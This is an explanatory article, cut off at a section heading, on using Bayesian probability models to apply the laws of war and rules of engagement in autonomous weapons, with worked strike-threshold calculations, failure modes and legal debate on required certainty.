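# Bayesian models of the laws of war and rules of engagement in autonomous weapons

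## What the law, the orders and a probability model each contribute

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, governs its use in armed conflict. IHL permits attacks only on certain people and things, but attackers often cannot be certain what they are looking at. Soldiers use judgement to resolve that doubt. Several writers have proposed that an autonomous weapon instead use a Bayesian model, a probability model that revises its estimates as evidence arrives, to estimate the probability that an object is a lawful target. The weapon could fire only when that probability was high enough and the shot fell within limits that people had set before the mission.

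Bayesian models of the laws of war and rules of engagement remain a proposal for autonomous weapons. Public sources describe no weapon in service that runs a full model of this kind, although they do describe air defences that fire by rules set in advance. Such a model would combine the law, the military orders for a particular operation, and an estimate of the actual situation. These three need to be separated before the proposal can be judged.

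### Between activation and impact

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026) treat this definition as the standard one in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. It covers weapons that an operator can override, as well as some very old devices, including missiles that home on radar emissions, missile interceptors and even landmines. Lundgren and Wood find the wording too broad because, read literally, it includes combat dogs. Their own base definition covers only machines, and it adds "if properly functioning" so that a broken weapon does not escape regulation.

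Lundgren and Wood are more critical of narrower definitions. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and other writers require a weapon that can change its own internal states. Lundgren and Wood reply that nobody could lawfully field a weapon that rewrites itself, because it could not pass an Article 36 review, the legal review of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires. Their argument is fair for a weapon that relearns its model during a mission, but it goes too far when they apply it to any change of internal state. A Bayesian model's running estimate for a truck is an internal state that changes with every new image, but if the formula stays fixed, testers can feed in the same evidence twice and get the same answer.

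Diplomats have settled on similar wording. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons that meets in Geneva, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" with no operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if a person has set the parameters of the target, so the draft covers a Bayesian weapon with limits fixed beforehand. In a United Nations transcript of the talks, a speaker who was apparently the chair distinguished between planners picking out a particular formation themselves and planners naming only a class of targets and leaving the system to determine which objects within it to attack. In the second case, the system remains within the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the definition workable and urged states to keep it in a working paper for the group (ICRC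 (2026)). The 2026 Geneva talks ended with two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

The encyclopaedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a commander who switches on a sentry gun that will engage any moving object within a given area. The commander has decided that there will be shooting in that area, and the gun determines at what and when. The commander could switch the gun off but may not have time, because a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than a sentry gun or a defence system such as the US Navy's Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome.

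The strike decision, meaning the decision to use force against a particular object at a particular moment, therefore falls after activation and before impact. Suppose a commander launches an armed drone at nine o'clock with orders to attack artillery inside a ten-kilometre box until noon. At 9:40 it detects a vehicle, at 9:41 it fires, and the munition lands half a minute later. Nobody at nine knew about this vehicle, or about the school bus that would pull up behind it. Either people ensured before nine that an attack on the vehicle would meet the law's requirements, or the weapon has to ensure it in the ninety seconds between detection and impact.

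### The rules that bind any attacker

Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty (ICRC, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*). They cover every attack "whether in offence or in defence" (Article 49), so a purely defensive weapon is not exempt. Israel and the United States never joined the treaty, as a speaker noted at a Sanremo roundtable, in proceedings from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). The speaker, in a personal capacity, said it is widely accepted that customary law also requires certain precautions in attack, but that states disagree about the exact scope of the customary rule. A legal setting that suits one army may therefore not suit its coalition partner.

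Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly participating in hostilities, and military objectives. Article 48 states the basic rule. Article 52(2) defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A farmer's lorry meets this definition while it is carrying shells to a gun battery but not when it is carrying turnips the next morning, and a classifier trained only to recognise lorries cannot tell the two cases apart. Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities.

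Article 50(1) requires attackers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. If someone on a roof is holding what could be a rifle or a length of pipe, attackers must presume that the person is a civilian. Article 52(3) contains a narrower presumption for objects. If attackers doubt whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, a school or a place of worship, for military action, they must presume that it is not. Neither article sets a numerical threshold for doubt, and lawyers dispute how much certainty an attacker needs.

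The proportionality rule prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated (Article 51(5)(b)). An attack can break this rule even when its target is lawful. A lone sniper is a lawful target, but flattening the apartment block under him with thirty families inside would almost certainly be disproportionate.

Article 57 requires attackers to verify targets, reduce civilian harm as far as feasible, and cancel an attack that proves unlawful. These duties are called precautions. Before striking a suspected depot beside a market, for example, a commander might order a second look, choose a smaller munition and wait until the stalls close. If two objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one that endangers civilians less. The duties to verify and to choose means fall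 on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which plainly means people. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attack to be cancelled if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it does not specify who must cancel it. When the attack uses an autonomous weapon, the weapon may be the only thing able to detect the problem.

US air-defence doctrine, set out in *JP 3-01*, has two orders that differ in how late they can stop an attack. "Cease engagement" halts the firing sequence against a target but lets missiles already in flight continue to intercept. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that requires crews to keep missiles in flight from intercepting, if technically possible. A decision rule that ends at launch has no equivalent of "hold fire".

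Article 41 protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight), meaning a person who is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend himself because of wounds or unconsciousness. The protection holds as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. A soldier who was a lawful target stops being one within seconds if he drops his rifle and raises his hands. The article also covers those whom an attacker *should* recognise as out of the fight, so the rule still applies when a weapon cannot perceive surrender. Other articles in the ICRC text protect the wounded (Article 10), medical units (Article 12) and medical vehicles (Article 21). An ambulance in an army convoy is an army vehicle, but attacking it is unlawful unless it has lost its protection. A model that estimates whether something is military, when the law depends on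 whether it is a lawful target, will therefore make confident mistakes.

### How orders narrow what the law permits

Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders stating when and how a force may use weapons. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids. For example, a commander can put a bridge off limits, even if it is a lawful target, because the army wants to use it later.

Air defence has the tidiest example. The weapons control statuses in *JP 3-01* fix the conditions under which fighters and ground-based weapons may engage, and there are three:

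| Status | What a unit may engage |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on the order of proper higher authority |
| Weapons tight (the normal status) | Only targets identified as hostile under the current ROE |
| Weapons free | Any target not positively identified as friendly under the current ROE |

The area air defence commander sets the status for the joint force and can delegate this to subordinates. Each status applies to a particular area and time, so different weapons in different places can be under different statuses at once. The status for ballistic missiles may also differ from the one for aircraft. Under weapons free and weapons tight, any unit that a missile directly threatens may normally engage it, whether the missile is friend or foe, an exception that a programmer could easily overlook. A glossary from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory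 bodies, gives the same three levels for weapons against small drones and calls them the rules of engagement of air defence, but in the joint doctrine they look more like settings that commanders adjust within the ROE.

Moving from weapons tight to weapons free changes how much evidence a crew needs and also reverses the default for unidentified aircraft. Weapons tight allows fire only at aircraft identified as hostile, whereas weapons free allows fire at any aircraft not positively identified as friendly. Suppose a model gives an approaching aircraft a 70% chance of being hostile, 25% of being a civil airliner and 5% of being friendly. Weapons hold rules out firing except in self-defence or under special orders. Under weapons tight, the decision depends on whether 70% counts as "identified", and the definition gives no percentage. Weapons free permits firing, because nothing has positively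 identified the aircraft as friendly. Yet there is still a 25% chance that it is a civil airliner, and the duty of precaution, which requires "all reasonable precautions" in operations at sea or in the air (Article 57(4)), still applies. Weapons free lifts a restriction set by commanders but leaves the legal restrictions in place, so a weapon that treated it as complete permission to fire would be applying the order incorrectly.

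### Prior, likelihood ratio, posterior

Bayesian reasoning applies to civilian questions as well as military ones. Suppose a library wants to know whether a reader leaving with one of its books has borrowed it. From past stocktaking, the librarians estimate that 1 in 100 books leaving with readers has not been borrowed. That figure is the prior, the probability assigned to a hypothesis before considering new evidence.

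Now the gate at the door sounds. It sounds for 90% of unborrowed books and, because tags sometimes stay live, for 3% of borrowed ones. The sound is therefore 30 times as probable if the book is unborrowed, and this number is the likelihood ratio. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by that ratio, so odds of 1 to 99 become 30 to 99, or a probability of about 23%. This is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Although the gate is a good detector, more than three-quarters of the readers who set it off have done nothing wrong, because honest readers are so much more common.

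A librarian then checks the register and finds no loan for the book. Every unborrowed book lacks a loan record, as do 5% of borrowed books because of mistakes at the desk, so the likelihood ratio is twenty. The odds that the book was not borrowed rise to 600 to 99, a probability of about 86%. This calculation treats the alarm and the missing record as independent evidence, but one fault could cause both. Suppose a broken checkout machine causes half of the gate's false alarms and also keeps those loans out of the register. At least half of the borrowed books that set off the gate will then be missing from the register too, so the second ratio is at most two and the posterior probability is no more than 38%.

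A Bayesian network guards against this error, provided that its builders know about the machine. The network is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain, such as whether the reader borrowed the book, whether the machine is faulty, whether the gate sounds, or whether the register shows a loan. Arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Once the machine has its own node with arrows to both gate and register, the arithmetic discounts the overlap. If the builders didn't think of the machine, the network will give a figure near 86% without any warning. A calibration check would reveal the problem by comparing stated probabilities with how often the stated thing turns out true. Of all the books that get 86%, about 86 in 100 should be unborrowed.

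War makes both the prior and the likelihood ratios harder to estimate. Nobody has a full count of who and what is on a battlefield, so the prior is partly a guess, and it changes when the front moves or refugees take to the road. Article 37(2) permits camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as ruses of war, so the enemy may legally manufacture evidence, and one good decoy can fool two sensors at once. Likelihood ratios measured on a test range may not hold against people who are trying to mislead the sensors.

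The presumption of civilian status belongs in the rule that turns the model's posterior into permission or refusal to attack, not in the prior. A prior estimates how things are, while the presumption governs what an attacker must do when the estimate leaves doubt. Starting every person at, say, 1% combatant would confuse the two. Nearly all the men in a front-line trench are combatants, so a model that starts from 1% there is badly calibrated. In a crowded town the same 1% might be too high, and the prior would then give civilians no added protection, even though the designer believed it implemented the presumption.

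### Questions of fact, value judgements and hard constraints

A posterior of 38% does not by itself settle whether the librarian should stop the reader. The library also has to weigh the embarrassment of a false accusation against the loss of a book, and it may forbid staff to search a child's bag, however strong the evidence. The rules on attack likewise divide into those that require weighing one outcome against another and those that forbid an act whatever the probability.

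| Condition for an attack | Where it comes from | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a military vehicle? | Articles 48 and 52(2) | Fact |
| Is this person surrendering or incapacitated? | Article 41 | Fact |
| How many civilians would the strike probably hurt? | Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 | Fact, as a forecast |
| Would destroying the object bring a definite military advantage? | Article 52(2) | Partly fact, partly a commander's assessment |
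| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | Article 51(5)(b) | Value judgement |
| Have the attackers done everything feasible to verify the target? | Article 57(2)(a) | Judgement about time, means and risk |
| Is the site on a no-strike list? | Orders | Hard constraint |
| Is the object outside the permitted area, or has the time run out? | Orders | Hard constraint |

A probability model can estimate the answers to the questions of fact, at least in principle, because each has a true answer that somebody could later discover. Even these questions usually need a legal decision first. For example, whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities becomes a question of fact only after lawyers have settled what conduct counts, such as whether it is enough to carry ammunition or keep watch from a window. The model can then estimate how likely it is that the person is doing something that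 counts.

For proportionality, the model supplies only the expected civilian deaths, which must then be weighed against military advantage. If there is a 20% chance that five people are in a house, the expected toll of destroying it is one death. A 1% chance of killing a hundred people also comes to one expected death, but many commanders would accept the first risk and refuse the second. The treaty does not specify how to choose between them, or how many deaths a given military advantage can justify. Better sensors would improve the 20% estimate but would not settle what counts as "excessive". Someone can program a fixed ratio of deaths to military advantage into the weapon, but that person has then made the value judgement in advance, for strikes nobody has yet seen. Setting the strike threshold, the posterior probability required before the rule permits fire, is also a value judgement,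 because it depends on how whoever sets it weighs a wrongful strike against a missed one.

A hard constraint forbids fire whatever the expected military gain. This makes hard constraints the easiest limits to state, test and audit, and the natural way to encode orders such as a boundary or a time limit. They can also stand in for legal rules that a machine would handle badly. For example, under Article 13 a civilian medical unit loses its protection only if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian function, for acts harmful to the enemy, and only after a warning has gone unheeded. A drone is unlikely to give that warning and check whether it is heeded, so orders can simply forbid the weapon to attack any hospital and leave people to decide when the exception applies.

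A "hard" constraint allows no trade-off, but applying it still involves uncertainty. A boundary around a village, like every geographic constraint, depends on an estimate of the weapon's position, which can be wrong. Lists also go out of date. Article 12(3) in the ICRC text invites the parties to notify each other of the location of their medical units, but an attacker must respect those units even without notification. A clinic that opened last week therefore has full protection even though it is on no list. For this reason, a no-strike list can only be used to refuse a shot. If a site is missing from the list, the question of whether it is a lawful target is still left to the model and to whoever set its threshold.

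The law, the orders and the situation also change at different speeds. States and their lawyers decide how to interpret the law, and they revise that interpretation seldom and slowly. Commanders change orders by the day or the hour. The situation changes by the second, and the model's estimate should change with it. If a single piece of software combines all three, a unit that wants more engagements could get them by raising the prior for "hostile", which would in effect loosen the orders but look like a revised estimate.

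Existing doctrine already separates the two. *JP 3-01* has a scale of air defence warnings, in which white means that an attack is improbable, yellow that it is probable, and red that it is imminent or in progress. The scale is a rough measure of probability, and in a Bayesian model it would inform the prior. A change of colour should prompt commanders to consider several actions, including a change of weapons control status, but it should not automatically prescribe any specific one. When the warning goes from yellow to red, a battery at weapons hold stays at weapons hold until someone with the authority orders otherwise.

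## A strike rule worked through with numbers

An invented case, with made-up numbers, shows how the law, the orders and the estimate combine in a decision about whether to strike a vehicle. An armed drone watches a road that both the enemy's army and civilians use. It receives reports about each vehicle, which are positive if the vehicle looks military and negative if it does not. A report could stand for any kind of evidence. To keep the arithmetic short, every military vehicle is a lawful target and nobody else is close enough to be harmed, so proportionality does not arise.

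### Deriving the strike threshold

Let G be the value of hitting a military vehicle and L the loss from hitting a civilian one, in the same units, and let not firing count as zero. If the probability that the vehicle is military is p, firing gains G with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p. Its expected value is

pG − (1 − p)L

Firing is better than not firing when this is above zero, which means when

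p > L / (L + G)

The right-hand side is the strike threshold. If hitting a civilian vehicle is 99 times as bad as hitting a military one is good, then L = 99G and the threshold is 0.99. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.9. The units cancel, so only the ratio of L to G matters.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. *Optimal Stopping in Sequential Clinical Prediction* (2026) derives the same formula in a few lines and calls it a standard result. In its version, the harm of needless treatment replaces L and the harm of missing the disease replaces G.

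Giving "not firing" a value of zero is a choice. An army lorry that drives on may deliver the shells that hit a village that night. The rule can reflect this by adding the harm a strike would prevent to G, which lowers the threshold.

### From reports to a posterior

In tests, there was a positive report for 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian vehicles, so the likelihood ratio of a positive report is 18. Judging by earlier counts, 5% of the vehicles on this road are military, so the prior odds are 1 to 19. One positive report raises the odds to 18 to 19, a probability of 0.49, and each further independent positive report multiplies them by 18. The table also gives the results if only 1% of the vehicles are military.

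| Reports on one vehicle | Posterior if 5% are military | Posterior if 1% are military |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| One positive | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Two positive | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Three positive | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| Three positive, one negative | 0.97 | 0.86 |

With a 5% prior, three positive reports raise the probability that the vehicle is military above the 0.99 threshold. With a 1% prior, the same three reports leave it below the threshold, and the rule no longer permits fire. The dividing line is a prior of about 1.7%, or one vehicle in 60. Three reports are therefore enough if one vehicle in 50 is military but not if one in 70 is, and few armies could measure traffic on an enemy road that precisely.

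As with the library's gate, the chance that a vehicle with a positive report is military depends on the prior, which is easy to overlook. Inferring a 95% chance because only 5% of civilian vehicles give a positive report ignores the prior, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a blood match that 5% of unconnected people would share raises a 1% chance that the defendant is the source to about 17%, not 95%.

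The rule has to count negative reports too. A military vehicle produces one 10% of the time and a civilian vehicle 95% of the time, so a single negative report cuts the odds that the vehicle is military to about a tenth of what they were. Suppose instead that the rule counted only positive reports and let the drone fire after any three. A civilian vehicle has a 1 in 8,000 chance of producing three false positives in three looks, but about a 1 in 87 chance of producing at least three in ten looks.

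The table also assumes that the reports are independent, which the library's alarm and missing record were not. If three analysts study the same photograph and each files a positive report, the drone has only one observation. The odds should therefore be multiplied by 18 only once, and the posterior stays at 0.49. Software that multiplied by 18 three times would compute a posterior of 0.997 and fire at a vehicle that was slightly more likely to be civilian than military.

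A British court made this mistake in the trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that a paediatrician put the chance of one cot death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, then squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But genes or conditions at home may make a second death much more likely. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and she later won on appeal.

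Bayesian networks can discount this kind of overlap. *Survey of Bayesian Network Applications to Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles (IAVs)* (Díaz de León Torres, Molina and Campoy, 2019) found promising laboratory work and called for tests in real situations. A reviewer can also look for dependence without knowing what any vehicle really was. If the prior is 5% and the reports are independent, a second report should confirm a positive first one about 46% of the time. If it nearly always does, the reports are probably copies of each other.

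### Why military gain should not lower the threshold

The formula creates a legal problem because the threshold depends on G, the value of hitting a military target. Suppose intelligence suggests that army lorries on this road are now carrying missiles, so that hitting one is worth 20 times as much as before. The threshold drops from 0.99 to 99/119, or 0.83. A vehicle with two positive reports, at 0.94, was below the old threshold but can now be attacked under the rule, even though the chance that it belongs to a family on their way to market is still about 6%. If G equalled L, the threshold would be 0.5.

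The principle of distinction does not allow this trade. Military advantage counts under proportionality, but only for attacks on lawful targets, and the presumption of civilian status applies even when an attack would bring a large advantage.

Haque (2012) writes in *Killing in the Fog of War* that leading states, scholars and practitioners have embraced a "Balancing Approach", in which the certainty a soldier needs varies with the military and humanitarian stakes. A threshold computed only from G and L is a pure case of that approach. In a seminar on the subject (Haque and Al-Hakim, 2012), Haque objected that balancing ignores the moral difference between killing people and failing to save them, and argued for a minimum level of certainty that soldiers must reach before they use deadly force.

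The simplest remedy is for people to set the threshold themselves, for example at 0.99, and take G out of it. Military gain can then count only as a reason not to fire. A commander may decide that an empty lorry is not worth a missile, but no cargo is valuable enough to justify firing at 0.94. Haque's position is similar, since he requires both a reasonable belief that the target is a combatant and a large enough gain. A reply to him, *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), would set the minimum at the preponderance of the evidence and drop the second requirement. How sure the law requires an attacker to be remains in dispute.

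For a single type of target, a fixed threshold of 0.99 is equivalent to weighing a wrongful strike against a successful one at 99 to 1. Whoever picks 0.99 over 0.999 accepts more wrongful strikes in exchange for more successful ones, and a threshold of 0.999 would have ruled out even the vehicle at 0.997. But people choose a fixed threshold once, openly and before the mission, whereas a computed threshold changes with every new estimate of a target's value. A unit that wanted to fire more often could lower the computed threshold by valuing its targets more highly.

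### Hard constraints and referral to a person

Under the complete rule, the drone checks the hard constraints, such as the permitted area, the time limit and the no-strike list, before it uses the posterior. If any check fails, the drone holds fire, even if the posterior is 0.997.

Writing a constraint as a very large loss instead would be a mistake, because enough positive reports could still permit a strike. If a designer protects vehicles parked at a hospital by setting L there at a million times G, the threshold becomes 0.999999. With a 5% prior, six independent positive reports would raise the probability above that threshold, and so would six copies of one false report if the software treated them as independent.

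Suppose people have decided that, once a vehicle passes the checks, the drone may fire at a probability of 0.99 or above, must hold fire below 0.90, and must refer anything in between to a person. A vehicle with two positive reports, at 0.94, then goes to an operator, who might order another look or know that today is market day. An operator who sees only the figure 0.94 has no basis for improving on it. If the link fails or nobody answers in time, the drone has to hold fire, because otherwise an enemy could take the decision away from the operator by jamming the radio.

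A band of fixed width ignores how well the testers know the error rates behind the posterior. A study of donated kidneys handles this better. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States are never transplanted, partly because finding a taker through the normal queue takes too long. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, built a model that recommends when to skip the queue. They derived a threshold from two costs, as above, and put a 99% confidence interval around each probability. The model recommends an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of the threshold. Otherwise it defers, as it did for 6.5% of the 21,574 kidneys in the test. A more complex model stood in for the human reviewers, so the study measured how often referral would be needed, not whether people would decide better.

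This test changes the result for the drone. Suppose the 5% false-positive rate comes from testing 400 civilian vehicles, 20 of which gave a positive report. The kind of interval that Pollack and colleagues used puts the true rate between about 2.9% and 8.6%. Even if every other number is exact, the posterior after three positive reports could then be anywhere from 0.984 to 0.999. Part of that range is below 0.99, so the drone should refer the case, although its best estimate is 0.997. Testing a little over twice as many vehicles and finding the same false-positive rate would narrow the range enough to permit fire. A strike rule needs this test only for firing, because holding fire is the default and requires no proof.

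### How the rule fails, and how a reviewer would notice

A threshold of 0.99 offers little protection if the model is overconfident. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, where missing a case counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one-third. An overconfident model pushes probabilities toward 0 or 1, so it gives a patient with a 40% chance of being ill a figure of 23%, which is below the threshold even though the true probability is above it. The same distortion would turn a true probability of 0.82 into 0.99, and the drone would then fire at vehicles that had a nearly one in five chance of being civilian.

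Models that are well calibrated in good conditions can become this overconfident when conditions change. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image models on satellite and aerial scenes, then added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five levels of severity. On clear images, the models averaged about 84% accuracy, and their confidence differed from their accuracy by less than four percentage points. At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34%, and the gap exceeded 20 points for all but one model. Almost all the models had become overconfident. A model's calibration on clear images barely predicted its calibration under cloud, so an army could not use clear-image results to pick the safest model.

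The usual repairs did not help much. Recalibrating on clear images left the gap under cloud unchanged, at about 40 points for the models trained on satellite and aerial imagery. One alternative method roughly halved the gap in heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues also tested referral by having the models set aside the tenth of images they were least confident about. The benefit shrank to nothing as conditions worsened, because the models were confident in many of their errors. The drone's referral band has the same weakness, since a wrong estimate of 0.997 never reaches the operator. The study used scenes rather than vehicles, artificial weather, and models that the researchers did not retrain for the task, so its percentages would not carry over to a weapon, but the models' overconfidence in poor conditions is still worrying.

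A reviewer who learns what each object really was can catch such a failure quickly. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, a study funded by the US Department of Defense, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell vehicles from animals without showing it any birds or aeroplanes. They kept a running score that rises when outcomes stop matching the stated probabilities. From image 3,501, half of the images showed birds or aeroplanes, and the score triggered an alarm at image 3,533. Franck and colleagues expect a slower alarm if new objects appear more gradually. The user must also choose in advance which kind of error the score should detect, and two of the four versions they tried missed the change.

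Wartime reviewers seldom get such clear answers. Vehicles that the drone spares drive away, so nobody learns what they were, and those it hits may be too badly burnt to identify. Official records can also be badly wrong. Just Security recounts an investigation by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal into more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017. They found that one strike in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. People chose those targets, but an autonomous weapon scored against similar records would look far better calibrated than it was. Reviewers may also disagree about the right answer, for instance over a pick-up that a militia borrows at weekends. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats such ambiguity as a separate source of calibration error.

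#### Outdated priors

The prior can go out of date overnight. Suppose the enemy's army withdraws and refugees take to the road, so that only 1% of vehicles are military, but the drone still uses a prior of 5%. After three positive reports, it displays a 0.997 probability that the vehicle is military, when the correct figure is 0.983. Strikes on civilian vehicles rise from 1 in 308 to 1 in 60. Even at that higher rate, there is a 19% chance that none of the first 100 strikes hits a civilian vehicle, so a clean record over 100 strikes would not show that the prior was still accurate.

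The rate of positive reports gives an earlier warning. When 5% of vehicles are military, about 9.3% of all first reports should be positive, and when 1% are, about 5.9% should be. Over a few thousand vehicles that drop would be obvious, even if nobody knew which vehicles were military. If the new prior is known, the correction is simple. Here it multiplies the odds by 19/99, which lowers the probability from 0.997 to 0.983. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, describes the same correction and cites research in which recalibrating on as few as 50 labelled examples recovered most of the lost calibration. Fifty would be far too few here, because if 1% of vehicles are military, a sample of that size will most likely contain none.

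A drop in positive reports can have other causes, though. If the army had stayed but camouflaged its vehicles, so that only 22% of them gave positive reports instead of 90%, the overall rate would have fallen to the same 5.9%. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), which proposes an audit method for lenders, treats a change in the base rate as one of several possible explanations and tests whether the errors fit it. A reviewer of the drone would need to do the same, because correcting the prior does not fix likelihood ratios that have changed.

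#### Missing hypotheses

The model divides vehicles into military and civilian, and does not account for civilian vehicles that look military. Suppose 4% of civilian vehicles are surplus army lorries owned by farmers, and these give positive reports 90% of the time, as military lorries do. If other civilian vehicles give them about 1.5% of the time, the overall false-positive rate is still 5%. The testers' figures for a single report are therefore correct, and the probability that a vehicle is military after one positive report is still 0.49.

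The true posterior after three positive reports is only 0.57, and nearly every civilian vehicle that gives three is a surplus lorry. Further looks will not help, because a surplus lorry looks like an army lorry however often the drone checks. After a hundred positive reports the true probability would still be 0.57, while the model's figure would have climbed towards certainty. The drone needs a different kind of evidence, such as where the lorry spends the night.

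This mistake is easy to make with Bayes's rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the odds form of the rule can compare two hypotheses that do not cover every possibility. After three positive reports, the odds for "army lorry" over "ordinary civilian lorry" are about 12,000 to 1. That figure is correct, but it does not account for surplus lorries, or for protected army vehicles such as ambulances. A reviewer could tell that the model was missing something if second reports confirmed positive first ones about 77% of the time instead of the expected 46%, but somebody would still have to investigate to discover the farmers' lorries.

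#### Deception by the enemy

Unlike weather, the enemy tries to fool the drone. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) describes a soldier in a tank who relies on a usually reliable data feed that an adversary has secretly replaced with a false one. Devitt expects adversaries to do the same to autonomous weapons. An enemy might want the drone to waste its missiles, or to kill civilians on camera. If the enemy forges two of the three reports so that they are positive for every vehicle, only the third carries information, and the true posterior after three positive reports is back to 0.49.

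Good calibration last month gives no protection against forged reports, since the enemy chooses when to start forging them. A sudden rise in positive reports would be a clue, and so would two sources that never disagree, but a patient enemy would avoid both by forging reports on only a few vehicles. Devitt suggests that a drone which normally identifies targets using its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence may have to withdraw if it loses contact with the operator and outside intelligence. The equivalent in the strike rule is to treat a missing report as missing, and never to replace it with a copy of one the drone already has.

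### How wrongful strikes add up

Now suppose the prior is correct, the reports are independent and the model is perfectly calibrated. Over a campaign, the drones examine 100,000 vehicles, of which 5,000 are military and 95,000 civilian, and they fire after three positive reports out of three. They hit about 3,645 military vehicles and 12 civilian ones. The military share of the vehicles hit matches the posterior of 0.997, so a calibration check would show no error.

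The number of wrongful strikes depends mainly on how many civilians pass by. Each civilian vehicle has a 1 in 8,000 chance of giving three false positives, regardless of how many army vehicles are on the road. If the army withdraws and the drones keep firing after three positive reports, they will still hit about 12 civilian vehicles but only 729 military ones for every 100,000 vehicles they examine. A weapon that can watch every road at once examines far more civilians than any patrol could, so it can wrongly hit more people than soldiers would, even if it is more accurate on each shot.

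Supporters could reasonably answer that 12 mistakes in 3,657 strikes would be an excellent record for human crews, but that figure holds only if the assumptions do. If an assumption is wrong, it is wrong for every drone that runs the same software. A gunner who mistakes a surplus lorry for an army one makes that mistake at one checkpoint, whereas a fleet of drones would make it across the province on the same afternoon.

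Requiring a fourth positive report would cut the expected number of civilian vehicles hit from 12 to fewer than one, but would let about 365 more military vehicles escape. Whoever sets the threshold should see both numbers before choosing. A threshold limits the risk of each strike but not the total risk across all strikes, so the orders also need a hard limit on the number of strikes. Under the three-report rule, a limit of 300 strikes before a compulsory review would allow about one wrongful strike, if the model was as good as its designers believed.

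## How sure an attacker must be under the law

A strike rule needs a threshold for how certain the attacker must be, and the law does not set one. Courts, armies and scholars use terms such as "reasonable" and "substantial" instead, and they disagree about whether the required certainty should be the same for every target.

### What the treaty leaves open

Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". According to an analysis in Lawfare, some levels of doubt bar an attack, but no authority or scholar now claims that even the slightest doubt does. Read literally, the article would rule out almost every attack on a person, because some doubt nearly always remains.

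The diplomats who drafted the protocol between 1974 and 1977 debated the wording but left the degree of doubt unsettled. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) describes two amendments that would at least have told soldiers what ends the presumption. Australia's would have kept it until the person's status was "otherwise established", and one from Belgium and Britain would have kept it until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both. Three participants later wrote in a commentary that attackers must act honestly on the information they have and not on speculation, a minimum that even the United States accepts. This minimum doesn't settle where the threshold falls between a hunch and near-certainty.

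Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at the US Military Academy, point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that the presumption in Article 52(3) does not cover means of transport, because these are not ordinarily used solely for civilian purposes. On that reading, an attacker who is unsure about a lorry must presume that the driver is a civilian but need not presume that the lorry is a civilian object. Schmitt and Schauss think it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on objects outside this presumption. A missile cannot hit a moving lorry and spare its driver, so the designers of a weapon that attacks vehicles would do better to apply the rule for people whenever someone may be inside.

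Article 57 requires attackers to "do everything feasible to verify" their targets, which is a duty of effort, not a level of certainty. An attack by a drone that puts the probability of a lawful target at 0.99 might still break this rule if the drone could have waited ten minutes for a second look without any disadvantage. What is feasible also varies from place to place. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) argues that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves, and that lawyers should ask when commanders must take greater care. If this is right, using the same model with the same threshold could be lawful over an empty desert but unlawful over a market town.

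### How courts and the US military treat doubt

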